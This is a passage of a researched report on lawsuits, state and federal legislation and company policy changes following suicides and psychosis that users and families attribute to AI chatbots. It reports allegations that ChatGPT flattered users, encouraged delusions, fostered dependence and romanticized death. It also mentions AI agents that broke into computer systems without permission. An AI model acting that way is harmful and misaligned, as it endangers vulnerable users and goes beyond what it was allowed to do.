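Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, up from the original twelve but short of the 50 the lawyers predicted. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and Schulman doesn't seem to have ruled on that argument or set a trial date.

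The next major dispute may be over which case is tried first. Judges often hold a bellwether trial, an early trial of one representative case, so that both sides can see what similar claims might be worth. The plaintiffs would presumably prefer to start with a case in which a teenager died and the chat log shows clear warning signs, while OpenAI would probably prefer one involving an adult who had been ill for years.

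#### The newest cases

On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four more suits in San Francisco. The best-documented suit is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April. His father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and convinced Mathias that people like him were bound to suffer. Charbel told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. His lawyers say Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

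The case will test how broadly the theory behind the first suits applies. Mathias's conversations took place about a year after the events in those suits, so they may have involved a later model than GPT-4o. Many teachers would also welcome a chatbot that discusses the Stoics with a bright teenager, so the stronger allegation is that ChatGPT continued to romanticize death after he began to express suicidal thoughts.

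Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also lists a suit by James Gates. Tech Justice Law expects the new cases to join JCCP 5431.

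Other suits have widened the range of claims. In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over medication advice ChatGPT allegedly gave her, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They accuse ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. Their case has little to do with sycophancy or dependence, and it would be harder to describe the injury as the same kind as Brooks's. Google faced a new suit in November over the death of a 13-year-old.

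### The Character.AI settlements and bankruptcy

The cases against Character.AI were further along. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed amounts.

After the two sides agree to settle, their lawyers still have to write and sign the final terms before anyone is paid, and a judge usually has to approve any settlement of a child's claim. Tech Justice Law's case list still described Garcia's suit as active when the group updated the entry on February 18, but the group may have left an old label in place.

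Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, which made any delay more important. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. It automatically pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to submit them to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. If a family had signed a settlement but not yet received Character.AI's share, that share would normally be treated as one of the company's debts.

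Character.AI owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney's $20 million is a stalking-horse bid, a first offer that sets the minimum for an auction. If that bid won and the debts were exactly $50 million, the sale would bring in 40 cents for each dollar owed. Families would probably receive less, because lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. Injury claims that nobody has valued yet could also increase the total debt.

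Reports differ on what Disney would get. CBS News describes a permanent, non-exclusive license to Character.AI's intellectual property. Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11* describes an offer for the company's assets, including the chatbot service. According to Slashdot's *Disney Offers $20 Million For Character.AI Assets As Startup Files For Bankruptcy* (2026), the bid covers some intellectual property and "company claims". These are presumably legal claims Character.AI has against others, not the families' claims against it.

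If Disney wants only a non-exclusive license, another buyer could pay for the rest, which would leave more money for the families and other creditors. But bankruptcy courts often let buyers take assets free of the seller's old debts, so the buyer could run the same chatbot service without being liable for earlier injuries.

Families who haven't settled may do better against the other defendants. The automatic pause on lawsuits normally protects only the company that filed for bankruptcy, and Google hasn't filed. Judge Anne Conway had let Garcia's claims against Google go ahead, and had ruled that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, could be sued in Florida because of their personal role in the product. Tech Justice Law called the ruling on the founders especially notable at the time, and it looks even more useful since the bankruptcy filing. Character.AI's insurers may also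 have to pay some claims.

Law360 reports that Character.AI blamed high development costs for going out of business, though its chief executive also listed legal problems among the causes. Running large language models is expensive, and many AI startups have run out of money without being sued, so the company might have failed even without the families' lawsuits.

### The suits by state attorneys general

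An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer and can sue a company for breaking consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), and the state sued the company in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight suits share the same counsel and large parts of their text. OpenAI now faces many of the same claims in nine state courts, and no California judge can coordinate those cases.

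The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Unlike the Raines, a state usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' argument, to show that a company misled customers. But penalties generally go to the state, so a family could receive nothing even if Iowa wins.

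#### Did the private cases prompt them?

The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and used sycophancy and humanlike emotion to make people dependent on it. Families and harmed users had already been making those allegations in private lawsuits for a year or more. Tech Justice Law says its cases and advocacy have drawn government attention to harmful AI products.

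A good rival explanation is that the states had a legal strategy that worked against Meta and applied it to the next big technology company. In August 2026, states reached a large settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that this may have "whetted the appetite" of attorneys general, and they note that both main accusations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

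The details fit that explanation rather well. The states also complain about bad tax advice, OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and AI agents that broke into computer systems, and none of those complaints came from grieving parents. The states filed on the same day as Habib, Hill, Works and Gates, so those four suits can't have prompted the states to sue. Florida's investigation began before Tiru Chabba's widow sued over the attack at Florida State University.

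The private cases probably gave the states some of their examples and made chatbot injuries a familiar issue. The Meta settlement showed that such suits can win money. If an attorney general cited a family's suit as the reason for acting, that would be much better evidence of direct influence than timing is.

### Publicity, documents, money and precedent

The lawsuits have been most successful at getting attention. A complaint gives journalists a detailed story, often with quotations from the chat log, and American law gives them considerable protection when they accurately report allegations made in court. The coverage brings in new clients and makes it harder for a company to dismiss a death as an isolated event. Millions of people may also read the plaintiff's account of a conversation years before the company presents its own to a jury.

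Plaintiffs have found it much harder to get internal documents than press coverage, and most of the published evidence comes from their own phones and computers. Some complaints do describe decisions inside OpenAI. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that families from Tumbler Ridge made such claims in September 2026. They alleged that officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes these claims, and no document or witness has yet confirmed them.

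OpenAI has disclosed some facts to defend itself, such as how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to crisis resources. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to receive terabytes of company data in the coordinated cases, and they expect protective orders that would let them see confidential records but not publish them. A settlement before trial could keep most of that material secret permanently.

The Character.AI settlements are the only known case of families in these lawsuits being paid or promised money, and bankruptcy may have made part of that money uncertain. OpenAI has much more money, but no harmed user or family is publicly known to have collected damages from it. The $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube gives both sides a rough idea of what a California jury might do, though that case concerned social media.

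The lawsuits have had the least effect on precedent, since Conway's ruling in *Garcia* doesn't bind other courts. Schulman's rulings won't either, although each one could decide the same issue for 33 plaintiffs at once. An appeal offers the best chance of binding precedent. Murphy's order sends appeals to California's First Appellate District, and a published decision from that court would bind trial judges across the state. If OpenAI settles before such a decision, the families will be paid, but the next plaintiff will have to argue from the beginning that a chatbot is a product.

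## From public testimony to legislation

Unlike a trial judge, a legislature can write one rule for every company, and it can act without proof that a chatbot caused a particular death. Families have therefore also given lawmakers the accounts in their lawsuits, often while the suits were still pending.

### What a harmed witness adds

Experts can supply many of the facts a lawmaker needs, including some that a single family couldn't find out. At a US Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media cited national polling in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37% of parents knew their children used AI. His organization had also tested Meta's chatbot through accounts posing as 14-year-olds. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he said only about one in five conversations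 with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help.

The parents at the hearing could describe from experience what happens after something goes wrong with a chatbot. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said that when she took her son to a psychologist, she was told that a chatbot "isn't real". She said Character.AI then forced her lawsuit into arbitration, a private process that replaces court. The company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Megan Garcia said the company had not let her see her son's last messages because it called them trade secrets.

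These accounts also make lawmakers care. Senator Richard Durbin told the hearing that when families described their tragedies, "an issue far away came close to home".

The usual objection is that moving individual cases are a poor basis for general rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that every new technology triggers a "legislative reflex" to protect children. ITIF says that age verification and bans cut children off from the benefits of social media instead of targeting its risks, and that legislators are repeating the mistake with chatbots.

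The objection has some force because hearings on chatbot harm feature the families with the worst outcomes, not teenagers who felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot. Garcia said that her son's case was not rare or isolated, and Raine (2025), in his written testimony for *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, described a "growing epidemic", but their experience can't establish how common such cases are or whether they are increasing.

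Some of the parents' testimony applies to other people. If Character.AI's standard contract caps its liability at $100, the cap affects everyone who accepted it, however unusual Doe's son was. A company policy of treating a dead child's messages as trade secrets would likewise affect other families. The testimony therefore gave lawmakers better grounds for rules on arbitration and access to chat logs than for estimating how dangerous chatbots are.

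### The Senate hearing of September 2025

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism heard five witnesses under oath. Each had five minutes for an opening statement, and then the senators asked questions. The witnesses wanted rather different things:

- **Jane Doe** asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and for families' right to sue in open court.
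- **Megan Garcia** wanted age checks to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. She also wanted companies to publish their research.
- **Matthew Raine** asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o.
- **Robbie Torney** asked for age assurance, no AI companions for minors, legal liability and public reporting of failures.
- **Mitch Prinstein** of the American Psychological Association wanted regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human, a ban on chatbots posing as therapists, and limits on the sale of children's data.

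No adult testified at the hearing about their own chatbot use. Most people in the Human Line Project's reports are adults, so senators got an unrepresentative picture of who reports harm. Raine did express concern for adults, saying he didn't "want a 20-year-old to be talked to the way my son was".

Nobody represented the companies either. The chair, Josh Hawley, said he had invited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other company representatives, but none came, so nobody challenged the parents' allegations or corrected small errors. For example, Doe had described a $100 cap, but senators called it an offer of $100, and she agreed when Hawley put it that way. NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI said outside the hearing that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer.

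After the hearing, Raine (2025) argued in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, that companies shouldn't be able to "hide behind fine print" to conceal evidence of harm to children. Adam Schiff, one of the senators who had sent him questions, later became the lead cosponsor of a chatbot bill.

At the hearing, several senators promised to let families sue, which Hawley said should be the first reform. Durbin described the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies over harm from their systems. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn promoted their Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on online platforms.

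A different bill, the GUARD Act, made the most progress. Hawley introduced it on October 28, six weeks after the hearing, to keep minors away from AI companions. Six of the seven senators who attended the hearing are now among its sponsors. Hawley was already investigating Meta before the hearing, so he might have written such a bill anyway, but he later told the committee that it was a response to cases of children whom chatbots had groomed or driven to suicide.

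At a November 2025 hearing on chatbots, a House subcommittee heard from two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher, but no families. The Human Line Project has brought cases involving adults to lawmakers in the US and Canada. Parents have testified for and against state bills.

### California's SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it in Sacramento months before she spoke in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that offers a companion chatbot in California must now:

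- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them into sexual conduct;
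- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often it referred users to crisis services.

#### The right to sue

SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets injured people, not only officials, sue under the law. According to a California Assembly analysis, a person injured by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. They can also ask a court to order the company to stop the violation.

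Suppose a company failed to send a 15-year-old boy 12 required reminders, and he could prove that he was injured as a result and suffered $2,000 in damages. He could recover $12,000 if a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, but only $2,000 if it counted them all as one.

A family suing under SB 243 doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product or that its design was defective. It still has to prove that the company broke one of the law's duties and that the violation caused an injury. Causation is also the hardest question in the existing lawsuits.

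#### How the bill became weaker

The version of the bill that the state Senate passed by 28 votes to 4 would have banned chatbots from manipulating user engagement, according to *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* by Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. Legislators dropped that ban and regular outside audits before the bill became law, and they limited the three-hour reminders to users the company knows are minors. Companies now have to count their own crisis referrals, while earlier versions also covered how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversations.

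Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups withdrew their support over these late changes. They objected to exempting voice assistants in smart speakers and some chatbots in video games, and to limiting the reminders to known minors. Garcia still supported the bill and welcomed it when Newsom signed it. She may have thought a weak law was better than none, while the groups had a stricter bill to fall back on.

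SB 243 probably would not have changed the best-known cases. The law measures referrals, so the many times ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine to crisis resources would count as successes, though his parents could argue that a protocol for preventing suicide content had failed. The law would have done even less for Allan Brooks, because he was an adult who knew he was talking to an AI, and his conversations were about mathematics.

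### The vetoed alternative

Those groups preferred AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act. Rogers (2026) explains that it would have prohibited companies from offering an AI companion to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for instance by encouraging self-harm. The legislature passed both bills in September 2025, after what Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California’s AI companion bills* calls a "lobbying blitz". Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether.

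He was probably right about the effect. AB 1064 required much the same guarantee of safety that Raine had demanded at the Senate hearing, and no company can yet give one for a language model. In the *DelusionEval* tests, even newer models sometimes endorsed false beliefs. Until companies can guarantee safety, a rule like AB 1064's would work as a ban. Its supporters could reply that we don't let companies sell other children's products that they can't make safe.

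Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 they combined the two into a single proposal with age assurance, parental controls and independent safety audits. The alliance was odd because bereaved parents whom Common Sense had supported were suing OpenAI. Common Sense still criticized the company after the deal, rating ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026.

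California's legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with a new bill, SB 1119. The Assembly's analysis cites the state's legal definition of a "dark pattern", an interface that undermines a user's choices, so the bill may be an attempt to restore limits on manipulative design that SB 243 had lost.

### The GUARD Act

Families visibly helped the GUARD Act advance. According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), parents wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees before the Judiciary Committee voted on the bill, asking for strict safeguards. Tech Oversight (2026) says that more than 400 parents wrote to the Judiciary Committee and that Maria Raine and Megan Garcia came to watch the vote. The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, by 22-0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

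Before the vote, however, the sponsors had narrowed the bill considerably. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions:

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Everyone who uses an AI chatbot | Only users of AI companions |
| AI companions for minors | Banned | Banned |
| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
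| Crime of promoting suicide or violence | Covers users of any age | Covers only minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas | Included | Removed |

Both versions also prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human or a licensed professional. Under both, typing in a birth date is not a sufficient age check. The later version explicitly allows companies to rely on age information from a bank, app store or device, if that information comes from a verified form of identification.

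Narrowing the age checks answered an obvious complaint, since adults would no longer have to prove their age to draft a letter. But it made the definition of an AI companion much more important. The new definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows affection or has conversations "involving emotional disclosures from the user". Character.AI's characters clearly fit. Some users start using ChatGPT for homework and later confide in it, as Raine says his son did, so OpenAI might have to check everyone's age anyway or train ChatGPT to avoid sounding like a friend.

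The change to the criminal offense hardly affects the families who lobbied for the bill, but it matters to adults harmed by chatbots. The original bill would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encouraged suicide, whatever the user's age. The new version would make this a crime only when a minor is involved.

Neither version of the act would let families sue under it, although Hawley and Durbin had emphasized the right to sue at the hearing. The US Attorney General could seek penalties, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. Neither version would stop a company from forcing a family into arbitration or withholding a child's messages, the problems on which the parents had been the most reliable witnesses.

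As of early December 2026, the GUARD Act is not law. It went onto the Senate's calendar in May, and unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In late June, the House overwhelmingly approved a package of online child-safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

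Senators have also introduced milder chatbot bills. Schiff and John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

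### The state laws of 2026

States have moved much faster than Congress. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. They are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Eichen and Leong find the laws broadly similar in requiring companies to say that the chatbot is an AI, take safety measures and give minors extra protection.

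Hawaii's legislature had also sent a bill to its governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

New York's legislature went furthest. In June it gave unanimous final passage to a bill that would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18. The state attorney general could fine companies up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). New York's existing companion chatbot law has been in effect since November 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that only the attorney general can enforce that law, whereas California lets injured people sue.

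Washington's law has a private right of action too. Oregon's also sets fixed damages, so plaintiffs don't have to prove how much money an injury cost them, according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*. In the other states, a family may have to rely on a busy official to enforce the law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* quotes a critic of the bills saying that attorneys general often have to ask for money.

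Most of this legislation concentrates on children, but the privacy group EPIC has proposed a model law for all users. Its *People-First Chatbot Bill* is based on the principle that chatbots are "products, not people". A statute that called chatbots products would settle the first issue in a product liability case in that state, which is whether a chatbot counts as a product. This would probably help adults like Brooks more than reminders to take a break.

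### A mother against a child-safety bill

The clearest conflict between a family and a bill meant to help such families was in Colorado, where Cynthia Montoya testified against HB26-1263, according to a House committee record from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Her daughter, Juliana Peralta, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The bill, which the legislature considered in 2026, requires chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI and prohibits rewards for spending more time with a chatbot. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee* quotes one of its sponsors, Senator Iman Jodeh, as saying that cases of chatbots encouraging children to commit suicide were "horrifying and unnecessary".

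Her allies believed the industry was behind it. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* claims that Google lobbyists wrote the bill to look like action while making real accountability harder. *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a first-person account of the Senate hearing from slowtechrevolution, complains that lawmakers tell parents what they want to hear and then either do nothing or pass bills that protect the companies. It also describes senators joking with Google lobbyists outside the chamber afterward.

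Supporters saw the bill as a sensible minimum. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2026) says the bill would protect users of all ages, especially young people. The state Senate passed it 24 to 11, and the governor signed it on May 29. Companies must report each year to the attorney general on how they respond to users in crisis, according to BillTrack50 (2026). As introduced, the bill left enforcement to the attorney general and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

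Montoya and the bill's supporters disagreed partly about what happens after a weak law passes. A weak law can do more harm than good if legislators then consider the problem solved, because it takes the place of a strong one, but it is a start if they come back and improve it. California's legislature took up companion chatbots again a year after SB 243, which counts in favor of the supporters. In Colorado, the attorney general's office later drafted detailed chatbot safety rules and took public comments from August to October, which gave families another chance to influence the result.

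### Google's part in drafting state bills

In September 2026, NPR reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) that technology companies were trying to write the states' safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products. NPR's reporting is better evidence of Google's involvement than Tech Oversight's claim, because Tech Oversight was campaigning against the Colorado bill.

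In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google calls for a federal law that includes disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a "pause-and-direct" protocol when users ask about self-harm. Colorado's law has rather similar provisions. This doesn't prove that Google wrote it, since these are obvious provisions for a moderate bill, and child-safety groups have asked for some of them too.

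Lobbying tends to succeed in the details of a bill's wording. Transformer describes similar bills in six states, with Google publicly supporting those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Under the Hawaii bill, some duties apply only if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Arizona's version protects only "an account holder who is a minor". If a 14-year-old used a free chatbot without an account and mentioned her eighth-grade homework, the company could easily guess her age, but Arizona's extra protections wouldn't apply to her.

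Companies disagree on the wording. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to these provisions, but for different reasons than the safety advocates.

Parents can get a senator's attention and make it embarrassing to vote no. Companies can pay people to follow dozens of bills at once and suggest definitions, which few parents have the time or legal training to do. In California and Congress, families helped bills advance, and the bills then became narrower before the final votes. This pattern is consistent with families having more influence over whether a bill passes and companies over what it says, though legislators also narrow bills for their own reasons, such as fear of a free speech lawsuit.

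### Should a federal law override the states?

Companies that operate nationwide would rather follow one law than dozens. Congress can give them a single law through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Families worry that Congress would override the state laws and put little or nothing in their place.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Garcia wrote a letter opposing the proposal, Harrison Dupré reports in *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*. The Senate rejected it that July by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt failed in December, according to The American Prospect (2026). State officials from both parties had also opposed the proposal, so the families were only partly responsible for its defeat. At the September hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether any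 witness thought blocking state laws was a good idea, and none did.

Since then, the disagreement has mostly been about what Congress would offer in exchange. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media thinks a strong federal law is unlikely, so he calls a weak one that overrides state laws a "nonstarter", as quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal framework that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety. That exception protects much of what the families have won, but it does less for adults, who depend on more general laws.

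The GUARD Act would set a minimum, leaving in place any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. A court might have to decide what that means. For example, California lets injured people sue, which the GUARD Act doesn't, but it also allows minors to use the companion chatbots that the Act would ban them from using.

### The case for a federal duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to look for foreseeable harms to minors before releasing a chatbot, take reasonable precautions and publish their test results. If a child was harmed anyway, a court could ask whether the company had done enough.

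The group argues that voluntary promises aren't a good substitute, because a company can quietly drop them. It also thinks OpenAI could have caught the failures Common Sense found in ChatGPT for Teens if the law had required a risk assessment. This is plausible, since an outside group found them by testing, but a legal requirement wouldn't guarantee that a company's own tests were as tough.

A duty of care is harder to satisfy through formal compliance alone than a list of specific rules is. A company can send every reminder that SB 243 requires while its chatbot tells a 16-year-old that his family doesn't understand him. But companies know what a specific rule requires, whereas nobody knows exactly which precautions are "reasonable" until courts have decided some cases. A cautious company might therefore have its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness with teenagers, and some teenagers would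 lose a source of help.

A duty written into law would also help plaintiffs in court, where OpenAI has disputed that it owed a duty to warn people about dangerous users. But the proposal covers only minors, so it would not help most of the people in the Human Line Project's reports.

The Kids Online Safety Act is a discouraging precedent. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had lobbied for it for years. Blumenthal said at the hearing that the Senate had passed it 91 to 3 and that technology companies had then blocked it in the House.

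### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and can act without a new statute. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The agency demanded details of how they build, test, monetize and safeguard their systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical questions for Congress in examining the harm of AI chatbots* (2025).

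The FTC's inquiry began shortly before the Senate hearing, so the parents' testimony can't have prompted it. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* describes the inquiry as one of a burst of actions that followed a news report about Meta's chatbots, including a warning letter from 44 state attorneys general to technology companies. The American Psychological Association had also complained to the FTC about chatbots that presented themselves as therapists. The families' lawsuits were already well known by then and may have contributed.

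The inquiry is a study that the FTC can use to publish findings or decide whether to investigate a company. By conducting it, the FTC isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's 2026 subpoenas belong to a separate investigation. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

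Campaigners would need more evidence to count these subpoenas as a response to reported harm. Anthropic wasn't part of the 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, and the best-known safety incidents of 2026 involved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that entered computer systems or acted on real websites without permission. Still, a request for documents about OpenAI's safeguards might well turn up records of how ChatGPT responds to users in a crisis.

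## Whether the groups changed company policies

Chatbot companies can change their products in a day, without waiting for a judge or a legislature. They have announced many safety changes since 2024, and campaigners have claimed credit for some.

Influence here means a change that would not have come then, or in that form, without the support groups, the families and their lawyers. A group that gets a company to release a planned feature six months early has influence, even if the feature wasn't its idea. Nobody can rerun 2025 without the lawsuits, but four tests help:

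- **Timing.** A change that came before the pressure can't be a response to it. OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, when the Human Line Project was about a month old and the Raines had not yet sued, so the groups can hardly claim that one.
- **Stated reasons.** A company that is being sued has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs, since their lawyers could quote it in court. Silence about a lawsuit therefore means little.
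- **Match.** A change that does what a group asked for is better evidence than a vaguely related one, especially if the demand was unusual.
- **Rival explanations.** Regulators, the press, the company's own data or its commercial interests might explain the change just as well.

These rival explanations aren't fully independent of the groups, because press articles about delusional spirals usually rely on accounts from harmed users. If OpenAI reacts to such an article, those users have had some influence, even if nobody at the company has heard of their group.

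### OpenAI's post on the day the Raines sued

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to do so now. It didn't name the Raines, but its explanation, given on the day they sued, comes close to an admission that the lawsuit influenced the timing.

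The lawsuit explains less of the content. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. This is close to what the Raines allege. But OpenAI said it had learned about this over time, so the suit affected when the public heard about the problem rather than when the company discovered it.

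A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, with parental controls due within a month. It said the work was already underway. Paoli (2025) partly supports this in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*, reporting that addressing mental health concerns was Simo's first task as OpenAI's head of applications. That shows the company took the problem seriously, but it doesn't explain why the problem had become so urgent.

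#### What internal data achieved without public pressure

The history of ChatGPT's break reminders gives a better idea of how far OpenAI would have gone on its own. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI and the lab published a study in March 2025 with troubling findings about heavy users. That month, executives were also getting emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations. OpenAI's safety researchers thought of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough.

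The company did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered. The reminders were already in use when the Raines sued.

The company had the data and an inexpensive remedy in March but used neither. Public accounts from harmed users seem to have led it to act, probably through newspapers more than through any organized group. This is one of the stronger cases for influence, though the bereaved families had little to do with it.

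### Parental controls and other changes at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk conversation. The alerts correspond closely to the Raines' complaint that OpenAI's software had flagged Adam's messages but nobody acted.

A plausible alternative explanation for OpenAI's promise of these controls is that parental controls are the standard remedy when the public worries about children online. Pressure from regulators is a weaker explanation, because the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry in September, after OpenAI's promise. OpenAI would probably have added the controls eventually, but the Raines probably made it do so sooner.

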